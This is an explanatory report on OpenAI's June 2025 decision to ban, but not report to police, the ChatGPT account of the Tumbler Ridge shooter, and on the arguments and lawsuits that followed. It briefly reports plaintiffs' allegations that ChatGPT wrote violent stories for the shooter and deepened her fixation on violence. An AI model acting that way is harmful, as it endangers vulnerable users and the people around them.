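# OpenAI's June 2025 debate over reporting Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations to the police

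## The shooting, the banned account and the February 2026 disclosure

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northeastern British Columbia, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, had found an account on which she described gun violence. Its staff discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, but the company decided against it and banned the account. The public first learned of this on 20 February 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted to go to the police and that their leaders had declined. OpenAI's chief executive has since apologised for the decision, and more than thirty lawsuits now challenge it.

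### The attack and the attacker

Tumbler Ridge has about 2,700 people and is more than 1,000 kilometres from Vancouver, according to The Associated Press' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, also polices the town. Most details of the attack below come from B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), a news release issued the day after the shootings.

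At about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time, the local police detachment received a report of an active shooter at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. Officers arrived within two minutes and came under fire as they approached. Minutes after entering, they found Van Rootselaar dead, apparently by suicide. She had killed a 39-year-old educator and five students at the school, four aged 12 and one aged 13. Police found two more victims at a house in the town, her 39-year-old mother and 11-year-old half-brother, whom she had killed before going to the school.

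Casualty figures vary between reports, but the safest short statement is eight killed and two seriously wounded. A count of nine deaths includes the shooter. Some early reports gave ten because police at first believed that a badly wounded girl had died. The figure of about 25 injured, found in reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), seems to come from the RCMP's mention of some 25 people with "possible injuries". In the same release, the RCMP said that medical staff at the local clinic had found no discernible physical injuries among those they assessed. Two victims, aged 12 and 19, were seriously wounded and flown to hospital. Both were still alive and in hospital on 13 February, according to B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

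Van Rootselaar lived in Tumbler Ridge and had attended the school until she was about 14. She was born on 4 August 2007 and was 17 when OpenAI reviewed her account in June 2025. The RCMP described her as a trans woman. A few outlets call her "he", and some sources use the name Jesse Strang, after her mother. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that police had dealt with her several times before the attack and had apprehended her more than once under the province's Mental Health Act. OpenAI does not appear to have told reporters whether its reviewers knew any of this, including her age.

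### From the flag to the disclosure

The dates below come from OpenAI, the police, the government of British Columbia and the press.

- June 2025: An automated system flags the account, that is, marks it for a person to look at. Trained staff read the conversations and consider both whether she has broken the rules and whether the case warrants a referral, meaning a report to the police on OpenAI's own initiative. OpenAI makes no referral and bans the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, set out this sequence in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She gave the month but not the day.
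- 10 February 2026: The shooting.
- 11 February: Police name Van Rootselaar. On the same day a representative of the British Columbia government meets OpenAI officials to talk about a possible office in Canada, at a meeting arranged weeks before.
- 12 February: OpenAI asks the province for a contact at the RCMP. The province passes the request to its director of policing, who connects the company with the police. This entry and the meeting of 11 February rest on the province's own statement, which appears in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026).
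- 13 February: The RCMP announces that a specialised team is assessing the shooter's online activity. It does not mention OpenAI.
- 20 February: The Wall Street Journal publishes its report. OpenAI confirms the ban and the decision not to make a referral, and an RCMP spokesman confirms that the company contacted police after the shootings.
- 24 February: Canadian ministers meet OpenAI.
- 26 February: O'Leary writes her letter. In it she discloses that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.
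- Late April: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publishes an apology in a local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines.

OpenAI told reporters that it had "proactively reached out" to the RCMP, and the dates mostly support this. The company asked for a police contact eight days before the public learned of the June decision from the Journal's article. The meeting of 11 February looks worse. OpenAI officials met a provincial representative on the day police named Van Rootselaar, yet the province says the company told no member of the government that it might hold evidence about the shootings. There may be an innocent explanation. The officials had come to discuss an office, and their colleagues may not have searched for the name yet, or may have recognised it without telling them. It is also normal to take evidence to the police rather than to a provincial official.

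### What the Journal reported

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarizes the Journal's article, by Georgia Wells. According to that article, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, and an automated review system flagged the messages. About a dozen employees discussed them. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided not to. Fox News (2026) gave the same outline and noted that the Journal attributed its description of the chats to "people familiar with the matter".

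Later retellings have blurred the number of employees involved. The dozen employees took part in the discussion or, in Fox's version, knew of the chats. Both outlets write only that "some" of them wanted to call the police, which could mean two people or ten. So the report does not support the claim that a dozen employees asked for a referral, or that the safety staff all agreed.

Accounts also differ on who decided not to alert the police. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, wrote that a dozen staffers debated alerting the authorities "but ultimately decided not to", which means the staffers made the decision themselves. Mother Jones (2026) and The Decoder instead attributed it to company leaders. The second version fits the rest of the story better, since employees who urge senior managers to act presumably cannot act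 alone. It leaves open which leaders decided and how much of the material they read.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI responded the same day, telling The Associated Press that it had identified the account in June 2025 and considered referring it to the RCMP. It said it had concluded that the activity did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and had banned the account for breaking its usage policy. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* quotes a passage that attributes the discovery to automated tools and human investigations that look for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities".

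The company and the newspaper agree that OpenAI flagged the account, considered referring it to the police, did not do so, and banned it. The company's statement, as news outlets carried it, contains much less about the debate. It omits how many employees took part, any sign that they disagreed, and the name and rank of the person who decided. It also contains almost nothing about the content of the chats, and CP24 referred only to "unspecified uses" that had raised alarm about possible violent intentions.

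The phrase "considered whether to refer" could equally describe a heated argument that went up to senior managers or a routine step in every violent case. Mother Jones wrote that OpenAI later confirmed the sequence of actions that the Journal had first reported. That is fair as far as the actions go, but the confirmation does not extend to the claim that some staff pressed unsuccessfully for a police report. OpenAI does not seem to have denied that claim either, and it probably would have answered such a damaging claim if it had a good answer. But its silence is weak evidence, particularly since it could expect to be sued.

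The wording of the threshold also varies slightly between versions. OpenAI described the test to The Associated Press in terms of risk but its finding in terms of planning, saying it had not identified "credible or imminent planning". O'Leary used nearly the same phrase six days later, with "and" in place of "or". Taken literally, "or" means the reviewers saw neither credible nor imminent planning, while "and" means they could have seen planning that looked credible but not imminent. The Associated Press was paraphrasing, so the difference may mean nothing. The shift from risk to planning matters more, because a person can be dangerous without having typed out a plan. O'Leary in effect acknowledged this when she wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack.

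OpenAI also gave reasons for keeping the threshold high. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reported the company's view that over-enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for instance when police arrive unannounced. A spokesperson told Fox News that the company has to weigh privacy and that referring users too freely can do unintended harm. Neither outlet reported OpenAI as saying that these general arguments for its policy decided the Van Rootselaar case in June 2025.

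### How far to trust each kind of source

Information about the decision comes from three sources, none of them neutral: OpenAI's statements, the unnamed people who spoke to the Journal, and the complaints that plaintiffs filed to begin their lawsuits.

OpenAI's statements are most believable where they damage the company. It had no reason to invent a flag, a discussion about calling the police and a decision not to call them. O'Leary's concession that OpenAI would refer the account under its newer rules if it discovered it today is believable for the same reason. The RCMP has separately confirmed that OpenAI got in touch after the shootings. The statements deserve less trust where they defend OpenAI's decisions. The company was judging its own conduct under its own rule when it said the chats fell short of the threshold, and at the time nobody outside the company and the police could compare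 the rule with the chats. OpenAI was also under political pressure. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said after a February meeting that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not do so quickly, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. A letter written in those circumstances is partly an argument for letting the company reform itself. Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities, but his apology added no new facts, and a spokesperson declined to go beyond his letter.

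The Journal's unnamed sources were the first public evidence that employees disagreed and that some took the matter to senior managers. The Journal presumably knows who they are and had reason to check them, and OpenAI's same-day confirmation of the outline suggests that they were well informed. But readers cannot tell whether these people were present for the discussion or heard about it afterwards, or whether they had argued for the losing side. After the massacre, employees who remembered wanting to call the police had more reason to come forward than colleagues who had thought the chats were fantasy, so the accounts could be accurate but unrepresentative. The Decoder, Fox News, Fortune and many others were repeating the Journal's report, so their coverage does not make it more reliable.

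Legal complaints call for the most care, because lawyers write them to win and no court has yet tested their claims. The wording also tends to get stronger as accounts are repeated. The Journal's sources spoke of scenarios involving gun violence, while the B.C. government (2026), in announcing that it was looking at legal action, wrote of "explicit, flagged threats". Much of the dispute over the June decision depends on whether the reviewers saw scenarios or threats.

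Complaints can still contain evidence when they quote documents. One 90-page complaint against OpenAI and Altman sets out the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT at length, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*. Readers will increasingly be able to check such quotations, because in early December 2026 a California judge ordered the conversations' release, as reported in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had tried to prevent the release, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

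*Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) describes filings that include exchanges from the day of the attack. Those exchanges took place eight months after the ban, so no reviewer could have read them in June 2025. Only the chats that were on the first account when OpenAI examined it are relevant to whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

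The chats also do not show what OpenAI's employees said to one another. As of 8 December 2026, no internal record of the debate, such as employees' messages, a written recommendation or a note of the decision, appears to have been published. The province cited "internal reports from OpenAI" for its statement that safety teams had flagged the prompts and that leaders had not told the police. It is unclear whether the phrase refers to documents the province has seen or only to press reports about the company's internal affairs.

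Such records may well exist. On 21 February, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that police were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by technology companies, including AI companies. The province's chief coroner has also ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI in the circumstances of the shooting, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

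## The case for telling the police

None of the employees who wanted to report Van Rootselaar appears to have publicly explained why. The Journal's sources briefly described their thinking, but most of the fuller arguments come from politicians, lawyers and specialists in violence who spoke after the massacre. They had the benefit of hindsight, so each argument has to be judged by how good it would have been in June 2025.

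### The employees' own reasons

According to The Decoder, the Journal reported that some employees saw the messages as red flags for possible real-world violence. Someone can think violence is unlikely and still want the police to check, so these employees may have agreed with their leaders that no attack was imminent but disagreed about how much danger justifies a call. Or they may have thought the danger was greater than their leaders did. The Journal's account, at least as other outlets relayed it, is consistent with both explanations.

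*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers thirty complaints that people present at the shooting filed in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which investigates serious misuse of its products, found that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. If so, the investigators thought the case met at least the "credible" half of OpenAI's threshold. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called several of the plaintiffs' claims about the decision false, but in the remarks Bond quotes, he did not say whether investigators had recommended a referral.

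British Columbia filed its own lawsuit on 21 September, which also alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province cites the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so its claim is not a second source.

### Outsiders who share their view

Premier David Eby has been the most prominent critic of the decision, and his position hardened quickly. On 21 February he called the first reports "profoundly disturbing" in a statement (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Two days later he said it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the killings (CFJC Today, *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). He was still "trying hard not to rush to judgment" (Mother Jones investigation, reposted by RBlind). By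 26 February he was telling reporters that the shooting "could have been prevented" (Global News, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). He went further in another report, saying that the decision had "resulted in the devastation" he saw in the town (CP24, *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban*, 2026).

In the meantime, O'Leary had conceded in a letter that OpenAI would now refer the account to the police, and had disclosed a second account. These were good reasons to think worse of the June decision, but they weren't evidence of what the police would have done with a report, so Eby seems to have grown more certain on that point than he could justify. He was not always so certain. CJDC-TV's *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge* quotes him recognising that the company came forward after the attack, while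 calling its earlier silence a "colossal, horrific mistake". After a call with Altman, he said only that OpenAI could "potentially" have prevented the tragedy, according to CTV News' *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community*.

The province's lawyers were less cautious. *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) quotes their assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". By then the province was seeking damages for its recovery costs, including a replacement school, so it had a financial reason to put the point strongly.

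Eby also argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", particularly when they face no apparent consequences for missing them. This complaint does not depend on whether calling the police would have worked. Q107's *B.C. premier says OpenAI CEO is prepared to apologize to Tumbler Ridge* reports that he asked Altman on a call for an apology and support for a national duty to report. When the apology came, he called it "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reported.

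Federal ministers have been less specific. Four of them, including Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, met OpenAI on 24 February and said afterwards that they were "disappointed". A Reuters report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375* attributes the disappointment to OpenAI's failure to bring new safety measures to the meeting. In September the federal government said that a new report about the shooter's chats raised "serious questions" about the company, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (2026). The ministers clearly wanted an explanation, but they did not say in these statements that the employees were right about the June decision. In the United States, Foushee and Thompson, two members of the House of Representatives, criticised OpenAI in a letter for declining to share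 the flagged messages with law enforcement.

Threat assessment specialists, who judge whether a person who alarms others is moving towards violence, have given the employees' view more general support. In Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, several said that chatbots make it far easier than ordinary internet use does for a troubled person to move from violent thoughts towards action. They described dangerous cases in which a chatbot's encouragement sped up a user's planning and somebody intervened before any violence. One source with psychiatric expertise said that more people may be vulnerable to this than the field had anticipated. The cases are confidential, and nobody can be sure that the averted attacks would otherwise have happened, but they suggest that these specialists think alarming chats call for early action.

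Some of the most useful support comes from OpenAI itself. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago", on the advice of mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Taken at face value, this means OpenAI moved towards a lower threshold, as the employees' position implied it should, before the shooting and so without the benefit of hindsight. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer. O'Leary's judgement that the June account would meet the new criteria is weaker evidence, because she made it after the attack, when it would have been very hard to conclude anything else.

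### Asking the police to look

OpenAI did not need to be sure that Van Rootselaar was dangerous before contacting the police. It could have told them what she had written and why it worried staff, without claiming that she was going to attack anyone. Officers could then have made their own checks and closed the file if they found nothing. On this view, a referral is a request for the police to investigate, and a company that requires credible and imminent planning before making one is trying to establish for itself what the police would investigate.

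Text alone is often a poor guide to what its author will do. *Pledging to Harm*, Hurt and Grant's study of the language of threats, gives two examples from 2015. In one, education officials received an email threatening bombings and assaults on schools, and the FBI later judged the threat not credible. In the other, a New York man published a plan to attack women that seemed too exaggerated to take seriously, and then injured four women. A reader with only the two texts might well have thought the emailed threat was the more dangerous.

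The Tyee (2026), a British Columbia news site, proposed that AI companies pass severe cases to an independent commission, where trained threat assessors would review them. The proposal follows the same reasoning, that the company should not decide internally, but it also aims to avoid an immediate armed police response. OpenAI did not have this option in June 2025 and would have had to go to the police directly. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, gave Bond another reason for outside review. He said the only people examining safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". Bond gives no sign that Marple knew of the June discussion.

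The police may not treat a report as a neutral request, which weakens the argument. A warning about gun violence from a large technology company could bring officers to a teenager's door and leave a lasting record. The argument works best for a referral that leads first to a records check or a telephone call, but OpenAI cannot dictate how the police respond.

### What the police could add

OpenAI had Van Rootselaar's account and conversations. The police might have been able to add information about the person's history, household and access to weapons. They also had their own history with Van Rootselaar, including apprehensions under the Mental Health Act.

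In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the legal scholar Robert Diab defends OpenAI. He asks readers to consider, before they blame the company, that Van Rootselaar was well known to police, and he argues that AI providers lack the context needed to tell when a threat is real. Supporters of a referral can accept both points and still argue that if the police have context the company lacks, the company has a reason to hand the case over.

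This seems to be the strongest argument for the employees' side, because it does not require the chats to be conclusive. Violent scenarios from a stranger may well be fiction, but they would look different to an officer who recognised the name from a mental health call. According to The Decoder, she also allegedly used Roblox, an online gaming platform, to act out a shooting at a mall. The police would not automatically have known about that, but a referral might have given them a reason to search. The argument assumes that officers would have connected the report to their own files and acted on it, and their earlier contacts with her had not prevented the attack.

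### What a ban leaves undone

OpenAI's main response in June 2025 was to ban Van Rootselaar's account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that most enforcement actions, including bans for violence, take place directly between the company and the user, so usually nobody else learns of them. After a ban, the user still has whatever intentions and access to weapons she had, and the company can no longer see what she is thinking. Survivors of the shooting argue that OpenAI should have told the police when it banned the account, according to The New York Times (2026).

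OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed Van Rootselaar's second account. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, writes that she used "various accounts" after the ban, although OpenAI has disclosed only one. Threat-assessment experts told Mother Jones that perpetrators often get past technology companies' restrictions and keep refining their plans. Plaintiffs therefore call OpenAI's action a mere "deactivation" rather than a ban, and point to a help article in which the company explained how a user could register again.

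A ban may still do some good. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT deepened the shooter's fixation on violence, and if they are right, banning her should have reduced the danger for as long as she stopped using it. Even though bans are weak, a company that reported everyone it banned for violent content would presumably report many people who were writing fiction or venting. It still has to decide how much danger justifies a report, which depends on how much harm is done by reporting a harmless user and by failing to report a dangerous one.

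### Weighing a needless report against a massacre

OpenAI's case for a high threshold rests partly on the distress that a needless police visit can cause. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims, asks whether the company's policies also accounted for the risk of not reporting. The firm was advertising for clients when it asked this, but the question is fair. A needless visit can frighten a family and occasionally do worse, while a massacre causes deaths that can't be undone. If the harm of a massacre is vastly larger, even a small chance of preventing one may justify calling the police.

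An inequality makes the argument more precise. Report if:

**p × q × H > (1 − p) × C**

- p is the chance that the user will carry out an attack if the company bans the account and does nothing more.
- q is the chance that a report prevents the attack, supposing that the user would otherwise carry it out.
- H is the harm of the attack.
- C is the harm of a needless report, meaning one about a user who would not have attacked anyone. It includes distress, lost privacy and the risk that a police visit goes badly.

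The left side is the harm the company can expect to prevent by reporting, and the right side is the harm it can expect to cause. H and C must be measured in the same unit. The inequality is meant to help the reader and is not OpenAI's rule. It leaves out some effects, such as the help that a needless visit might bring to a distressed teenager, or the possibility that police contact provokes an attack.

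Suppose that a needless report does 1 unit of harm, a massacre is 10,000 times as bad, 1 in 500 users who write such messages will attack, and a report would stop 1 in 10 of those attacks. Each report would then prevent an average of 0.002 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 2 units of harm and cause 0.998 × 1, or about 1 unit, so the company should report. The table changes one number at a time. All of its numbers are invented and are not estimates of the Van Rootselaar case.

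| Invented case | p | q | H | C | Left side | Right side | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 2 | about 1 | Yes |
| Attack less likely | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 | about 1 | No |
| Report less likely to work | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 | about 1 | No |
| Needless report more harmful | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 5 | 2 | about 5 | No |

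In the starting case, 499 of every 500 users would never have attacked anyone, and the company would make about 5,000 reports for each attack it prevented. Even so, the expected benefit of reporting exceeds the expected harm. So the belief that a user will probably never hurt anyone doesn't by itself justify staying silent. This is the most important point the inequality adds to the employees' case, since they reportedly spoke only of possible violence.

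People on both sides can accept the inequality and agree that H is enormous. They disagree about p, q and C, and modest changes to any of these can reverse the answer. Estimating p is the hardest in practice. With the other starting numbers unchanged, the break-even value of p is about 1 in 1,000, and someone reading a set of chats probably couldn't tell a 1 in 500 risk from a 1 in 5,000 risk. A reviewer who multiplies a guess at p by a huge H could justify reporting almost anybody.

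The inequality has no separate term for imminence. An attack eight months away does as much harm as one tomorrow, and the delay may give police and doctors more time to intervene, which would raise q. But people often abandon distant plans, which lowers p. A threshold that always requires imminence will therefore exclude some cases worth reporting.

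## The case for not telling the police

Defenders of OpenAI's decision can accept that a policy of reporting only imminent threats will miss some attackers, and still argue that a company with access to the private writing of hundreds of millions of people should call the police only in rare cases. Their case depends on what the reviewers could see in June 2025, rather than on how the decision turned out, and on what would happen if OpenAI reported everyone who wrote similar things.

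### OpenAI's stated reasons

The threshold seems to be the only reason OpenAI has publicly given for not reporting this particular account. O'Leary added that the company had judged the account on "what we could see at that time". The qualification is fair, since the reviewers presumably did not have the police's files on Van Rootselaar.

O'Leary's letter does not explain why a case must be both credible and imminent, but the rule has a sensible defence. Requiring credibility screens out fiction and boasting. Requiring imminence reserves police reports for cases where milder action would not work in time. A ban is milder partly because the user can appeal it, as OpenAI explains in its account of how it enforces its rules, whereas nobody can take back a police report in the same way.

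Privacy was part of OpenAI's general reasoning. The company was citing it before the shooting, though plaintiffs now call it a pretext. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring users at risk of self-harm to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are "uniquely private". So OpenAI was willing to accept some risk to users' lives to protect their privacy. But the same post allowed referrals when a user posed an imminent threat to other people, so privacy alone can't explain why the company didn't report a user who had described gun violence.

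OpenAI's remaining reason was that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. Van Rootselaar was 17, so this reason applies to her if the reviewers knew or guessed her age. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Evan Solomon said his February meeting with the company covered how it handles referrals when young people may be involved. He did not describe the procedure.

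### Dark thoughts and private conversations

People write about violence for many reasons. In Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez said that current models cannot "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. He said a company that set its threshold too low could wrongly flag a novelist who asks a chatbot how a murder plot might unfold. Barez was talking about AI models. Trained people read Van Rootselaar's chats, and they may do better than a model, but they were still judging a stranger from text.

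The same article describes an August 2026 case in which Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told San Francisco police about a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to own a gun. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and police neither charged nor detained him. He may have been lying, so this isn't clearly a false positive. OpenAI's defenders can point out that a man who says he was joking ended up in a police report that reached a newspaper. OpenAI's critics can reply that the police handled the report without drastic action, which is roughly what the critics wanted in Van Rootselaar's case.

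Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that a great deal of what passes through ChatGPT could suggest some kind of harm, and that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it, including messages from people with mental health problems. If he is right, a referral may just pass an ambiguous text from one uncertain reader to another who has the power to arrest people. This is a good argument against leaving such judgments to the police in general, but it is weaker here, given the RCMP's own history with Van Rootselaar.

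Fear of being reported may also stop people from confiding in chatbots. Many users treat a chatbot like a diary or a friend and ask it about their health, relationships and money (Osman, 2026, *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*). *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) argues that people disclose distress to chatbots because the exchange feels private and free of judgement, and that the most vulnerable users may stop if their disclosures can bring the police. ChatGPT would then have fewer chances to direct them to help, and OpenAI would see fewer warning signs.

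Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, acknowledges that nobody has studied this effect. Osman cites a Leger poll in which 83 per cent of Canadians were worried about their privacy with AI, but people can worry about privacy and still confide. Users also have to know about the reports to be deterred by them. One confidential referral in June 2025 would probably have deterred nobody, but a regular practice would eventually become public.

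### The August 2025 backlash

OpenAI made its practice public two months after the Van Rootselaar decision, in its August post on mental health and ChatGPT. It wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

Al-Sibai collected reactions to OpenAI's practice in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Many readers objected that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse, and Al-Sibai noted that police had killed a man in a crisis involving AI earlier that year. The novelist John Darnielle wrote sarcastically that involving the police would "surely help". Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, cited Edward Snowden's revelations that technology companies had cooperated with American surveillance, and thought it reasonable to suspect that OpenAI was already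 passing chats to the government. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about the effect on criminal defence lawyers, who often have to write about crimes.

Al-Sibai added that a hoaxer could pose as someone else and type threats into ChatGPT so that police would raid that person's home. She also pointed out that Altman had recently called for ChatGPT conversations to have the kind of privacy people expect from a therapist, lawyer or doctor.

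In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, the German news site heise online asked whether OpenAI scanned every conversation, including those of paying customers who had kept their chats out of AI training. It also asked whether the company would contact the police where the user lived or those near its own offices. The second question matters for a user in a small Canadian town. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police only after the shooting, which suggests that a referral in June 2025 might not have had an obvious recipient.

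Not all commentators blamed the company. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, thought the policy was a predictable result of lawsuits against OpenAI over what unwell users had done.

These are selected comments, mostly from people who post about technology online, so they don't show how many users objected. They also came too late to influence the June decision. But they do show that people criticised OpenAI for reporting users at all before anyone criticised it for failing to report Van Rootselaar. The policy that angered them already limited reports to imminent threats. Six months later, politicians were attacking the company for being too slow to call the police under much the same policy. The two groups may have had few members in common, and their anger doesn't show that either was right, but OpenAI could not have chosen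 a threshold that everyone would accept.

### Companies that report to the state

Several of the August critics feared that OpenAI would become an arm of the police, and Canadian privacy advocates raised the same objection after the shooting. The police cannot ordinarily search everyone's private writing for suspicious passages. If a company does this and reports what it finds, the police get much the same result without having to justify the search.

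Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, told BetaKit that the case raised the question of how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". She was surprised that OpenAI had volunteered information after the shooting instead of waiting for a legal order. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that governments with the power to demand personal information will always find a reason to use it, and that terrible events make privacy seem less important than it is. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of Parliament, has proposed a bill that covers AI platforms but lets a judge decide whether anyone should get access to personal information.

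Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, was more torn. She told Al Jazeera, in an article carried by Dominican Republic Post, that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far for me". But she also found it hard to dismiss the worry that AI gives people information that could help them commit mass killings. She considered compulsory reporting especially difficult where companies do not already screen chats for threats. OpenAI already screens them.

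### Geist's argument for transparency

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, developed the objection most fully in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a newspaper column that he reposted in March 2026. He distinguishes what a chatbot writes from what its users write. Lawmakers have mostly worried about what chatbots write, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of suicide. Requiring companies to monitor users and report more of them is a different kind of rule. If the standard for reporting is too low, harmless users could face police investigations "or worse".

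Geist doubts that such a rule could stop at chatbots. Emails, text messages and documents stored online also pass through technology companies, so the same standard would presumably cover nearly everything people write. He told BetaKit that he saw no significant difference between monitoring chats and having Google monitor and report on emails.

Geist thinks Canada lacks information. A federal minister had to summon executives to Ottawa to learn how OpenAI handled dangerous users. Geist would require companies to publish their safety policies, including their standard for going beyond a ban, and to report each year how many disclosures they make to police and governments. If the published standards looked too strict, the government could work out uniform ones that balance safety and privacy better. He wants companies to publish this information before the government sets any national rules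 on reporting, and he opposes a general lowering of the threshold for going to the police. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 259*, he proposed an AI Transparency Act.

In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) argues against simply adding chatbots to the Online Harms Act, a bill that lapsed in 2025 and the government was expected to revive. The bill dealt with social media, where a harmful post can reach a large audience. It exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, except material that sexually victimises children. These limits followed widespread criticism of a 2021 government proposal for active monitoring and rapid reports to the police. Geist argues that chats resemble private messages, so covering them would mean removing protections that the government added deliberately.

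This history gives OpenAI some support that does not depend on hindsight. Well before June 2025, Canadians had debated whether technology companies should monitor private communications for the police, and the government had backed away from requiring it. But the bill would not have stopped a company from voluntarily reporting a user who worried its staff.

Other Canadian experts have answered these points, though without naming Geist. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) call for the bill to cover chatbots and for a regulator to enforce it. They share much of Geist's concern about privacy and call OpenAI's worry about over-enforcement "not entirely unreasonable", but they object that the company made the trade-off alone and in secret. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, also favours including chatbots but told Osman that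 the government would have to define the reporting threshold very narrowly. Bélisle-Pipon wants Parliament to set the threshold and independent professionals to assess flagged chats.

Giansante disagrees with Geist more sharply in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. She wants enforceable duties to report, and points out that banks must report transactions linked to terrorism and that health professionals have duties to report dangerous patients. The second example complicates Altman's comparison with therapists, since even therapist confidentiality has exceptions.

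Publishing the threshold, as Geist proposes, would not by itself have led anyone to report Van Rootselaar. Canadians might have read it in advance and demanded a lower one, but the reaction in August 2025 suggests that some would have demanded a higher one.

### Opposing a duty and defending the decision

Much of the case for not telling the police, including the objections to state surveillance and most of Geist's argument, is about whether the law should force companies to report users. Someone could accept all of these arguments and still think that OpenAI should have contacted the police in June 2025, because a voluntary report about one account requires no new law or monitoring.

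The arguments that do defend the decision are narrower. The chats may have been too ambiguous to count as a credible and imminent danger, and a police visit might have needlessly hurt a troubled 17-year-old. In his column, Geist concedes that a report would have been better in hindsight, but says people should judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them. In February, without access to the chats, he told BetaKit that from what he had heard, OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable". If investigators did recommend a referral, as plaintiffs have since alleged, it is much less clear that OpenAI passes his test.

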